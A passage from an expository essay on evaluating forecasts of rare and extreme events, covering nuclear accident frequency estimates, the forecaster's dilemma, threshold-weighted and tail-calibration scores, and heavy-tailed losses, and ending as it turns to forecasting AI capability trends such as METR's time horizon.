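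A longer scoring period raises the expected count. Over 20 years the first forecaster expects one event and gives [0, 3], while the second expects 0.02 and still gives [0, 0]. The second would need a period of about 52 years before her interval widened to [0, 1]. The lower end rises above zero only when the expected count passes 3, which takes 60 years for the first forecaster and about 3,000 for the second. But a grader who uses a 20-year period gets only one score every 20 years, and the process has probably changed in the meantime.

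Pooling many similar units gives the same increase without the wait. Suppose there are 400 chemical plants. If each plant averages one accident in 1,000 years, the expected total is 0.4 a year and the 90% interval is [0, 2]. If each averages one in 20 years, the expected total is 20 and the interval is [13, 28]. A single year of data would almost certainly show which forecaster was closer. Pooling is the most powerful of these remedies, but it requires the strongest assumptions about the units.

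### Scoring the chance of at least one event

The organiser can drop the interval and ask for the probability of at least one event, which is 1 − e^(−μ). The two forecasters now give different answers, 4.9% and 0.1%, and the organiser can grade them with the Brier score or the log score. Evidence remains scarce whichever scoring rule the organiser uses.

Take two forecasters who put the annual chance of an accident at 0.1% and 1%. A year without an accident has a probability of 0.999 according to the first and 0.990 according to the second, so it favours the first by a factor of 0.999/0.990, or about 1.009. If the years are independent, these factors multiply. The number of accident-free years needed for odds of 20 to 1 is

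ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.990) ≈ 331.

One accident favours the second forecaster by 10 to 1, which offsets the evidence from about 254 quiet years. Even if the true annual probability is exactly 0.1%, there is a 28% chance of at least one accident during the 331 years.

The log score matches this arithmetic exactly, because the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the odds. The Brier score weights the same evidence slightly differently. The two forecasters' Brier scores differ by 0.000099 points in a quiet year and by 0.0179 in a year with an accident, so one accident cancels about 181 quiet years.

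Evidence can refute a very low estimate much faster than it can confirm one. Raju (2014) gives an example from aviation in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 aircraft would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If Boeing's estimate were right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about one in 74,000. A similarly short period without smoke could not have confirmed the estimate. Judging forecasters only after disasters would still be a mistake, because it favours those who always predict one.

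### The rule of three

Even when no event has occurred, a grader can work out which rates are hard to reconcile with the record. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of an event, the chance of no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The rule of three therefore puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability at about 3/n after n trials without an event. A hundred accident-free years give a bound of 3% a year, and a bound of one in 1,000 would require 3,000.

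The bound is the highest rate at which so long a run without an event would still have had a 5% chance, not an estimate of the rate. People regularly read much more into such a run. Raju quotes India's prime minister, who in 2011 called the safety record of the country's nuclear plants "impeccable" over 335 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). By the time of Raju's paper, India had reached 394 reactor-years without a major accident. Even with that record, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in 130 reactor-years. Raju's Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, gives only a 33% probability that the Indian rate is below one in 1,000 reactor-years.

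The Rasmussen report of 1975, which began the systematic use of risk calculations in the nuclear industry, made a similar slip. It described some 200 reactor-years without a fuel-melting accident as significant, and it concluded that core damage would happen once in 20,000 years. But even if accidents happened once in 2,000 reactor-years, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in 200 reactor-years.

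### How many forecasts a coverage check needs

Checking coverage also takes more data than most forecasters produce, even for common events. Suppose a grader wants to know whether a forecaster's 90% intervals really hold 90% of outcomes or only 80%. She accepts a 5% risk of accusing a calibrated forecaster, and she wants an 80% chance of catching one whose coverage is 80%. The usual normal approximation gives

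n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In 69 forecasts, a calibrated forecaster misses about 7 times and the overconfident one about 14 times. The grader objects at 12 or more misses. The exact chance of catching the overconfident forecaster is 75%, so 69 forecasts are slightly too few to reach 80%.

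The number of forecasts needed grows quickly with the nominal level. Telling 98% coverage from 99%, which is again a doubling of the miss rate, takes about 790 forecasts by the same formula. This is another drawback of asking for 99% intervals when events are rare.

These figures assume independent outcomes. If one recession or one storm decides many questions at once, the forecaster tends to hit or miss on all of them together. When every pair of results among n questions has a correlation ρ, they carry as much information about coverage as

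n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ρ = 0.2, 69 questions are worth fewer than 5. Adding more of the same kind barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Spreading the questions over unrelated subjects works better. If they come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, every three questions count as one, and the grader needs 207 in place of 69.

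### Nuclear core damage: the published estimates

Nuclear power is the best numerical example of this, because engineers have published estimated accident frequencies for decades, some with uncertainty ranges, and these can be compared with a long operating record.

Core damage frequency is the rate per reactor-year of accidents that damage a reactor's core. Analysts estimate it through probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the chains of failures that could lead to core damage, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. For Unit 1 of the Surry plant in the United States, Sandia National Laboratories' *Analysis of core damage frequency* estimated a mean of 4.05 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about one accident in 25,000 years, with a 5% bound of 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ and a 95% bound of 1.34 × 10⁻⁴. The upper bound is about 20 times the lower, even though the estimate covers only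 accidents that start inside the plant. The interval can't be scored directly because it is for a rate, which no one can observe.

The Surry analysis was part of NUREG-1150, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of five plants. Each plant's 90% range spanned between one and two orders of magnitude. NUREG-1150 advises caution with any figure below 10⁻⁵, because the analysts may have left out events that matter more than the ones they included.

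Manufacturers' figures for newer designs are far below that line. Raju lists 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ for Areva's EPR, 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-built VVER reactors at Kudankulam in India. EDF Energy gives 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the British version of the EPR and notes that the calculation excludes earthquakes.

A year of observation is unlikely to distinguish these estimates, even if it covers every power reactor in the world. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, 417 reactors were in operation in July 2026. At one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the ceiling American regulators set as a goal, the expected number worldwide is 0.042 a year. At Areva's rate it is 0.0003. The estimates differ by a factor of 140, but the central 90% interval for next year's count is [0, 0] in both cases. It widens to [0, 1] only for rates above about one accident in 8,100 reactor-years.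 By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, or 72 years for 417 reactors. For Areva's figure it would take about 10,000 years.

### Which accidents count

Reactor accidents have happened, so the record holds more information than a run of zeros would, but published counts differ. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the industry's own body, counts three significant accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events that damaged a core in over 19,000 reactor-years to the end of 2021, treating Fukushima as a single event.

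Raju takes a middle course, starting from a list of 25 cases and keeping only those at commercial reactors with a significant fuel meltdown. This removes experimental facilities such as Enrico Fermi Unit 1 and Lucens, but keeps little-known cases such as Saint-Laurent in France, where 50 kg of fuel melted in 1969. He counts eight damaged reactors in 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, or six accidents if the three Fukushima reactors count as one.

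Whether the old safety goal looks plausible depends on this choice. The last column below gives the probability of at least that many accidents if the true rate were one in 10,000 reactor-years and accidents followed a Poisson distribution.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per | Chance at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 32% |
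| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 | 0.5% |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 | 0.02% |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 | 0.003% |

A core damage rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years is consistent with the industry's count but nearly untenable on the others. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, compared with about one expected at that rate.

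Raju says it is incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. He is right for estimating the average rate, but not for calculating the probabilities in the last column, because the Poisson model assumes that accidents are independent and a single tsunami caused all three. I would therefore not use the row with eight accidents as a test.

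The same uncertainty about definitions would affect a forecast question. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reports that no authoritative and comprehensive public record of accidents exists, so it compiles one from the literature. It puts the worldwide chance of at least one accident in five years at 14% for level 7, the top of the international severity scale, and at 67% for level 4 or above. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the 90% interval for a five-year count is [0, 1] for level 7 and [0, 3] for level 4 or above.

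### What pooling assumes

Raju uses the pooled record to test the manufacturers' figures. Again treating all rates as equally plausible at the outset, he finds a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true core damage frequency is as low as Areva's figure, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ if Fukushima counts as one accident. To allow for possible safety improvements since the accidents, which happened at older reactors, he also lets the rate fall exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability is then still only about 10⁻¹¹ on the more favourable count.

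That second result depends heavily on Raju's assumption that safety has improved by a factor of 50 at most since the early reactors. Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the average rate he observes, so that cap nearly rules it out before any data are considered. He acknowledges that the cap affects the numbers. The record is strong evidence that the industry's past calculations were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence about a new design that contributed no reactor-years to it.

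Pooling across plants raises a similar problem. If the reactors fail independently, their total number of failures follows a Poisson distribution even when their individual rates differ, so we can forecast the total without assuming the reactors are alike. But the total can only be used to estimate the average rate. One forecaster might give all 417 reactors the same risk, and another might assign nearly all the risk to twenty of them. If both make the same forecast of the total, they get the same score, although a regulator deciding which plants to close would need to know which forecaster was right.

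Risk does differ between plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission attributes the low risk of blackout accidents at the Peach Bottom plant to unusually good maintenance and to four diesel generators that its two units can share. But some of the published differences may come from the analysts rather than the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a critic of the industry, compared the Wolf Creek and Callaway plants, which were built to be identical. In the published assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway.

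The assumption that failures are independent is more dangerous, because it can be wrong within a single reactor as well as between reactors. General Electric argued in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million annual chance of catastrophic failure, because three subsystems would all have to fail and each failed once in a hundred years. Multiplying those chances is correct only if nothing can disable all three together. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing twelve would be about 10⁻¹¹.

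*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) formalises the difficulty. Where no core damage has occurred, analysts must infer its frequency from the events that could start an accident and the performance of the protections against them. These two processes depend on each other, and estimating their joint behaviour would take more data than plant records contain. Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, ask similar questions about the historical record: whether accidents at one site are independent, whether the known accidents are a random sample of all accidents, and how much operators learn from them.

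Analysts can also pool records partially when they have reason to think a country is safer or more dangerous than the rest of the world. In Raju's method, an analyst who believes the country's accident rate is κ times the rate elsewhere divides the foreign reactor-years by κ before adding them to the domestic ones. France had 1,874 reactor-years without a large release of radioactivity by the end of 2012, and the rest of the world had five large releases in 13,373. If French reactors are twice as safe as those elsewhere, κ is 0.5, and the combined record is five releases in 28,620 reactor-years, or one in about 5,700. France's record alone would only have excluded rates above one in 625.

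Raju suggests setting κ by comparing the numbers of less severe incidents, which are common enough to estimate. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds 0.0034 incidents and accidents per plant-year for 1990 to 2011, with a standard error of 0.0008. That is about 1.33 a year worldwide, enough to give a 90% interval of [0, 3]. But this method assumes that minor incidents rise and fall in proportion to severe ones, and that every country reports them equally well. If reporting differs, a country whose operators report more of their minor incidents would look more dangerous by comparison.

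## Extreme outcomes and the tail beyond the interval

When a disaster happens, people tend to judge forecasters by that one case. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A higher court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) list many such episodes in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They show that if graders look only at the cases where disaster struck, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. They call this the forecaster's dilemma.

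### Why the extremist wins

Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the dilemma with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. Both are normal with mean 0, so the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution and always reports 0. The extremist also knows μ but reports μ + 2.5. The table gives their mean absolute errors over all 10,000 outcomes and over the roughly 5% above 1.64.

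| Forecaster | Report | All outcomes | Outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | μ | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | μ + 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases, because extreme outcomes are mostly due to noise. When the outcome is 2, μ is on average only a third of that, about 0.67. The perfect forecaster is then 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist, at 3.17, is only 1.17 too high. A grader who selects the highest outcomes selects the cases where the unpredictable noise was positive, and the extremist's constant upward bias compensates for it.

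Interval scores have the same problem. Suppose the perfect forecaster and the extremist both give 90% intervals of the correct width, centred on their reports. The expected Winkler score over all outcomes is about 3.4 for the perfect forecaster and 26 for the extremist. Over only the outcomes above 1.64, the scores are about 7 and 5, respectively.

The dilemma is most severe when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. They name macroeconomics and earthquake prediction as fields where the noise is probably too large for this to happen.

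They also found the dilemma in real forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. They scored four statistical models with the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for whole distributions on which lower is better. For growth one quarter ahead, the best model, whose parameters and volatility could drift over time, scored 0.292, and a simpler model with fixed parameters scored 0.330. In the roughly 10% of quarters when growth was below 0.1%, the simpler model did slightly better, scoring 0.654 against 0.659. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible because the current-quarter forecasts used more information.

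Human forecasters show a similar pattern. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang's finding that economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

A grader might keep every case but multiply the score by a weight w(y) that is larger for extreme outcomes. This also makes a proper score improper. Let g be the density that the forecaster believes and S₀ a proper score. Her expected weighted score for a report F is

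∫ w(y) S₀(F, y) g(y) dy = c ∫ S₀(F, y) g_w(y) dy,

where g_w(y) = w(y)g(y)/c, and c is the constant that makes g_w integrate to 1. The right-hand side is c times the expected score of someone who believes g_w. Since S₀ is proper, her best report is g_w, which exaggerates the chance of whatever outcomes the grader weights heavily. Dropping the ordinary cases is the special case in which their weight is zero.

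Suppose a forecaster believes that next year's flood losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 million dollars. Her central 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30 million. The grader announces that only years with losses above 20 million will count. For an exponential distribution, the amount by which a loss exceeds any level has the same distribution as the loss itself. Her best report is therefore her honest interval moved up by 20 million, to 20.5 to 50 million, even though she believes next year's loss has only a 12% chance of falling in it. The distortion is smaller if years with losses above 20 million instead count ten times as much as other years, in which case her best upper end is 45 million.

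Selecting cases by the forecast can also encourage manipulation. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems, A and B, on heavy rain. The team running B sees A's forecasts first. If the agency scores only the hours for which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's team can report exactly 20 mm whenever it expects that number to beat A's forecast, so that the hour is counted. If the agency scores only the hours for which A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's team can cap its forecasts at 19.9 mm to avoid any further comparison. Selection by forecast, which Lerch and colleagues consider unproblematic, is suitable for checking the calibration of forecasts made in good faith, but not for a contest whose rules the contestants know.

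### Stressing extremes without rewarding alarm

Graders can stress extremes safely by attaching the weight to a threshold instead of the outcome. The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score is

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

For each x, the squared term is a Brier score for the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be x or less. Each of these scores is proper, and so is their weighted sum if the weights are fixed in advance. Cases without an extreme outcome still count, because a forecaster who gave one a high probability scores worse when none occurs. In the simulation, with a weight of 1 above 1.64 and 0 below, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. For American growth, with a similar weight on quarters below 0.1%, the model with drifting parameters again scored better, 0.052 against 0.062.

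The interval score allows the same thing through the choice of g, the increasing function that sets its scale. Taggart shows that a score for a single quantile emphasises high values if g is flat below a threshold t and rises above it. The same holds for intervals, since the interval score is a sum of two quantile scores. The simplest choice is g(x) = max(x, t). The grader takes the outcome and both ends of the interval, raises any that are below t to t, and then computes the Winkler score as usual. With t = 20 million, the interval of 0.5 to 30 million becomes 20 to 30 million. A loss of 5 million counts as 20 million and scores 10, and a loss of 35 million scores 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

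The next table compares the expected scores of the honest interval and the alarmist interval of 20.5 to 50 million if losses follow the exponential distribution with a mean of 10 million.

| Method of grading | Honest (0.5 to 30) | Alarmist (20.5 to 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Winkler score, all years | 39.7 | 267 |
| Winkler score, only years with losses above 20 | 103 | 39.7 |
| Winkler score with g(x) = max(x, 20), all years | 20.0 | 39.5 |

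The threshold score does not distinguish between values below t, here 20 million. Intervals of 0.5 million to 30 million and 15 million to 30 million therefore always tie, as do any two intervals that lie entirely below 20 million. The score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper. A g that rises slowly below the threshold and steeply above it avoids these ties, but it lets ordinary outcomes affect the score somewhat.

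A grader can also publish the two parts separately. Since max(x, t) + min(x, t) = x + t, the scores computed with max and with min add up to the ordinary Winkler score. Taggart gives a simulated example of such a split, using squared error. System A made small errors when the outcome was below 10 and large ones when it was above, while System B's errors were of similar size throughout. Over 10,000 outcomes, their mean squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, too close to tell the systems apart. The part for values above 10 was 3.53 for A and 1.36 for B, and the part for values below 10 was 0.61 for A and 2.65 for B.

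Taggart also explains the threshold t in terms of users' decisions. Suppose each user acts when the forecast exceeds some trigger, such as the flood loss at which sandbags become worth buying. A quantile score averages users' regret, relative to decisions based on a perfect forecast, over all possible triggers. The part of the score above t averages only over triggers above t. An organiser should therefore choose t according to the decisions the forecasts will inform.

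A very high threshold makes the score less informative. If no outcome exceeds it, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability to exceeding it automatically gets the best score. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two forecasts: a normal distribution, whose upper tail was too thin, and an equal mixture of that normal distribution and the true one. The mixture was the better forecast, but as the threshold rose, tests based on the threshold-weighted score favoured the normal distribution more often. The threshold interval score has the same weakness. With t = 20 and no loss above 20 million, an upper end of 21 scores better than one of 30. Lerch and colleagues conclude that weighted scores add little power to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Weighting makes a score reflect what users care about, but it doesn't make up for a shortage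 of extreme outcomes.

### Equal intervals with different tails

Suppose two forecasters both give an interval of 1 to 40 million dollars for flood losses, but one expects losses above 40 million to be around 60 million and the other expects them to be around 6 billion. Both forecasters get the same result on each of these scores, even in a year with a 6-billion-dollar flood. Adding 99% and 99.9% intervals would probably separate these two, but not forecasters who disagree only about losses beyond the outermost interval.

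Severity does affect the score that both receive. If b is the honest upper end of a central interval, the outcome exceeds it with probability α/2, so the expected value of the terms that involve b is

b + (2/α) × (α/2) × E[Y − b | Y > b] = E[Y | Y > b].

This is the mean outcome beyond the upper end. Similarly, the lower-end terms contribute minus the mean outcome below the lower end. An honest forecaster's expected Winkler score is therefore the distance between these two means. For the exponential flood losses, the mean beyond 30 million is 40 million and the mean below 0.5 million is about 0.3 million, which gives the 39.7 in the table. A high average score can therefore reflect severe losses as well as poor forecasting.

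### Why no score can elicit the heaviness of a tail

If an organiser asks forecasters directly how heavy the tail is, no score can reward honest answers, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. The extreme value index γ is a standard measure of heaviness. For a heavy tail, the chance of exceeding a large value x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−1/γ). Doubling x divides that chance by four when γ = 0.5, but only by two when γ = 1.

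Take two distributions, F₀ with an index of 0.25 and F₁ with an index of 0.5. The argument has three premises:

1. A score that elicits the index must make 0.25 the better report under F₀ and 0.5 the better report under F₁.
2. If a forecaster gives F₁ a probability λ and F₀ the rest, her expected score for any report is the average of its expected scores under the two distributions, with weights λ and 1 − λ.
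3. The index of the mixture is 0.5 however small λ is, provided it is above zero. The chance of exceeding x is roughly λx⁻² + (1 − λ)x⁻⁴, and for large enough x the second term is negligible.

The first two premises imply that a forecaster with a small enough λ expects a better score from reporting 0.25, although her honest answer under the third is 0.5. No score can satisfy all three premises, so the index is not elicitable. The shortest interval is not elicitable either, for a similar reason, because a tiny probability can change the correct answer completely.

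Organisers can avoid this problem for some quantities, such as the variance. No score elicits the variance by itself, but forecasters can report the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square, and the organiser can compute the variance from those. Brehmer and Strokorb show that this doesn't work for the tail. If γ can be arbitrarily large, no finite list of elicitable quantities determines it, as long as those quantities change continuously when distributions are mixed and can vary over a full range of values.

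Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Let G be the true distribution, F one with a heavier tail, and F_λ the mixture that gives F a weight of λ and G the rest. Write S̄(P, Q) for the expected score of report P when outcomes follow Q. Then

(1 − λ) S̄(F_λ, G) = S̄(F_λ, F_λ) − λ S̄(F_λ, F)

≤ S̄(G, F_λ) − λ S̄(F, F)

= (1 − λ) S̄(G, G) + λ [S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)].

The equalities hold because the expected score under a mixture is an average. The inequality uses propriety twice: F_λ is the best report if outcomes follow F_λ, and F is the best report if they follow F. Dividing by 1 − λ gives

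S̄(F_λ, G) − S̄(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)].

The term in square brackets does not depend on λ, so the penalty for wrongly reporting F_λ approaches zero as λ does, while the index of F_λ stays equal to that of F.

The flood example shows how little a wrong tail can worsen the expected score. Let G be the exponential distribution with a mean of 10 million dollars, and let F give a loss above x million dollars a probability of (1 + x/10)⁻², which has an index of 0.5. A forecaster who mixes 1% of F into G raises her probability of a flood costing over a billion dollars from about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to about one in a million. Her expected continuous ranked probability score under G rises from 5 to 5.000026.

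The theorem assumes that expected scores are finite, and it shows only that some large errors about the tail barely worsen the expected score. A strictly proper score still ranks the truth first, if only by a tiny margin. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that people rarely need the index itself and mostly use it to estimate a high quantile or the mean loss beyond one, both of which scores can elicit. That is a good reply in theory, but billion-dollar floods are so rare that even a proper score for their probability would take far too long to separate the forecasters.

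### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that the theorem still holds when several proper scores are combined. They propose checking the tail for calibration instead. Each forecaster gives a full distribution F. The grader chooses a high threshold t and makes two checks.

The occurrence check divides the number of outcomes above t by the number the forecaster expected, which is the sum of her probabilities 1 − F(t) over all cases. The ratio should be close to 1. The severity check uses only the outcomes above t and computes for each

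z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

For an outcome y above a threshold t, z is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of y or less, given that the outcome exceeded t. If her tail is right, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. For an exponential forecast with a mean of 10 million and a threshold of 20 million, a loss of 27 million gives z = 0.50, so about half of the losses above 20 million should exceed 27 million. If most values of z are close to 1, her tail is too light.

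A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other. If she halves the true probability of every loss above t, her z values are still evenly spread, but such losses occur twice as often as she predicted. The severity check selects cases by outcome but avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because it compares those outcomes with the forecaster's own distribution above t. The occurrence check detects forecasters who always predict disaster. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist gives outcomes above 1.64 an average probability of about 81%, but they occur 5% of the time.

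Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They corrected a large weather model's raw forecasts in two ways, one assuming that rainfall follows a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail. The logistic forecasts were about 1% better on the continuous ranked probability score, but their tails were clearly too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, a calibrated forecaster would have had practically no chance of doing this badly on either check.

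The extreme value forecasts did much better, but they still failed some checks. At 15 mm they passed the severity check easily (p = 0.83) and narrowly failed the occurrence check at the usual 5% level (p = 0.04). At 5 and 10 mm they passed the occurrence check but failed the severity check. The tests assume that cases are independent, but one storm can soak many stations on the same day, so the tests probably overstate the evidence against all of the forecasts.

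Checking tail calibration also requires many extreme outcomes. The 15 mm threshold was near the 99.5th percentile of earlier rainfall, which would leave roughly 400 readings above it, and few disaster records contain that many extreme events. The severity check also needs a full distribution, because with 90% intervals alone a grader can only check whether about 5% of outcomes fall above the upper ends. Calibration does not measure skill either. A forecaster who ignores the current weather and issues the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is still calibrated in the tail. Allen and colleagues suggest preferring forecasts that remain calibrated when the grader takes more information into account, but they acknowledge that this cannot rank two forecasters who are both miscalibrated.

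### Asking for the mean beyond the endpoint

To get a severity estimate that can be scored, an organiser can ask for the mean outcome beyond the upper end of the interval. In finance this mean is called expected shortfall, and the upper end, which is a quantile, is called value at risk. Expected shortfall is not elicitable alone, but Brehmer and Strokorb cite a result by Fissler and Ziegel that it is elicitable together with the quantile.

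The Winkler score provides one way to build such a joint score. Let W be the part that depends on the upper end b:

W = b + (2/α)(y − b)₊,

where (y − b)₊ is y − b if that is positive and zero otherwise. The expected value of W is lowest when b is the honest quantile, and its lowest value is the mean beyond b, as shown above. Now let the forecaster also report e, her estimate of that mean, and for positive losses score the pair by

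S = log e + W/e.

If the expected value of W is m, the expected value of S is log e + m/e. Its derivative with respect to e is 1/e − m/e², which is zero at e = m. The expected score has its minimum there, log m + 1. This minimum falls as m falls, so the forecaster also wants the b that minimises m, which is the true quantile. Her best report is therefore the true quantile and the true mean beyond it.

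This score separates the two flood forecasters who tied before. Both report b = 40 million, but the first reports e = 60 million and the second e = 6 billion. If losses beyond 40 million average 60 million, the first forecaster's expected score is 5.1 and the second's is 8.7. If they average 6 billion, the expected scores are 104 and 9.7.

The evidence still accumulates slowly. In a year with losses below 40 million, the forecaster who reported 60 million scores 4.8 and the other scores 8.7, whichever of them is right. Only floods with losses above 40 million, which happen about once in twenty years, can reverse that lead, and the largest may account for most of the mean. If the average of 6 billion comes mainly from a flood that happens once in 10,000 years, the forecaster who ignores it will probably lead for centuries. A flood that left nobody to keep the record would never count against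 her. Forecasters can also agree on the mean beyond the endpoint but disagree about how losses are distributed around it.

### Losses with an infinite mean

For some heavy-tailed distributions, the mean beyond the endpoint is not finite. Suppose the probability of a loss above x million dollars is 1/x for x ≥ 1, which is a tail with γ = 1. The 5% quantile is 1.05 million and the 95% quantile is 20 million, so the central 90% interval is well defined. But the mean loss is infinite, because the integral of 1/x grows without bound, and the honest forecaster's expected Winkler score is infinite too.

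In practice, her average score never settles, because every so often a loss is large enough to dominate the whole record. For this distribution, the typical average score rises by about 20 × ln 10, or 46 points, each time the record becomes ten times longer. Real losses have some upper limit, but if it is high enough, a record of any realistic length behaves the same way.

The difference between two forecasters' scores is much better behaved. Suppose their upper ends are b₁ and b₂, with b₁ below b₂, and their lower ends are equal. If the outcome is below b₁, the first forecaster leads by the difference in width, b₂ − b₁. If the outcome is above b₂, both pay for the miss, but the first pays for an extra distance of b₂ − b₁, so the second leads by

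(2/α)(b₂ − b₁) − (b₂ − b₁) = (2/α − 1)(b₂ − b₁).

If two 90% intervals differ only in their upper ends, b₁ and b₂, an outcome above both makes their interval scores differ by 19 times the gap between b₁ and b₂, however large the outcome is. An outcome between b₁ and b₂ gives a smaller difference. The same bound holds for intervals that differ only in their lower ends. Because the difference is bounded, it has a finite mean, so its average over many independent years converges even though neither average score does.

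The honest forecaster also wins this comparison. The expected amount by which the score for b₂ exceeds the score for b₁ is

(b₂ − b₁) − (2/α) ∫ P(Y > x) dx,

where the integral runs from b₁ to b₂. With P(Y > x) = 1/x, a rival who gives an upper end of 40 million in place of 20 loses by 20 − 20 × ln 2, or 6.1 points a year on average. One who gives 10 million loses by 3.9 points a year. Brehmer and Gneiting's condition that the mean be finite is therefore necessary for a finite expected score, but not for ranking two forecasters. Patience is still necessary. The yearly difference between upper ends of 20 and 40 million has a standard deviation of about 69 points, so it would take about 500 years for the average lead to reach twice its standard error.

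The comparison works only if the grader subtracts scores for the same years. If the forecasters cover different years, the one who happened to cover the largest loss will look much worse. Dividing one average score by the other, a common way to report skill, also fails because the same huge losses dominate both averages, and the ratio drifts towards 1 even if one forecaster is clearly better.

The bound that preserves the ranking also makes it insensitive to severity. Once a loss exceeds both upper ends, a flood of 50 million dollars and a flood of 50 billion change the gap between the two forecasters' scores by the same amount. Asking for expected shortfall doesn't help, because it is infinite for this distribution. An organiser can instead ask for a higher quantile, such as the level that losses exceed once in a thousand years, which is 1 billion dollars here. She can also score everything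 on the log scale, where the losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so expected scores are finite. Forecasters can then report the mean logarithm of the losses beyond the upper end, which here corresponds to a loss of about 54 million dollars.

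## AI capability forecasts when the trend changes

Outcomes are plentiful in AI capability forecasting because companies publish test results with almost every new model. The main difficulty is distribution shift, which means that the process generating outcomes changes and past data no longer represent the future. For example, a company may adopt a new training method that makes a long-standing trend steeper.

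Under a proper score, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, whether or not the process has changed, because past data matter only through her beliefs at the time. If she sees a 20% chance that the trend will steepen, her best report is the interval that accounts for that chance.

A good average score in the past predicts future skill only if the process being forecast stays the same. Suppose a quantity varies around a known level with a standard deviation of 10. One forecaster always gives the correct 90% interval, which is 33 wide, and her expected Winkler score is 41 (lower is better). A rival gives intervals twice as wide, and his expected score is 66. After ten years of monthly forecasts, she will almost certainly have the better record. If the standard deviation then doubles and neither changes their intervals, her expected score rises to 125 and his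 to 83, so their ranking reverses even though both records were accurate.

### A forecast of METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI capability. It gives each model a set of software tasks and estimates how long a human expert needs for each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of completing a task to the time an expert needs for it. The model's 50% time horizon is the expert time at which its chance of success is 50%.

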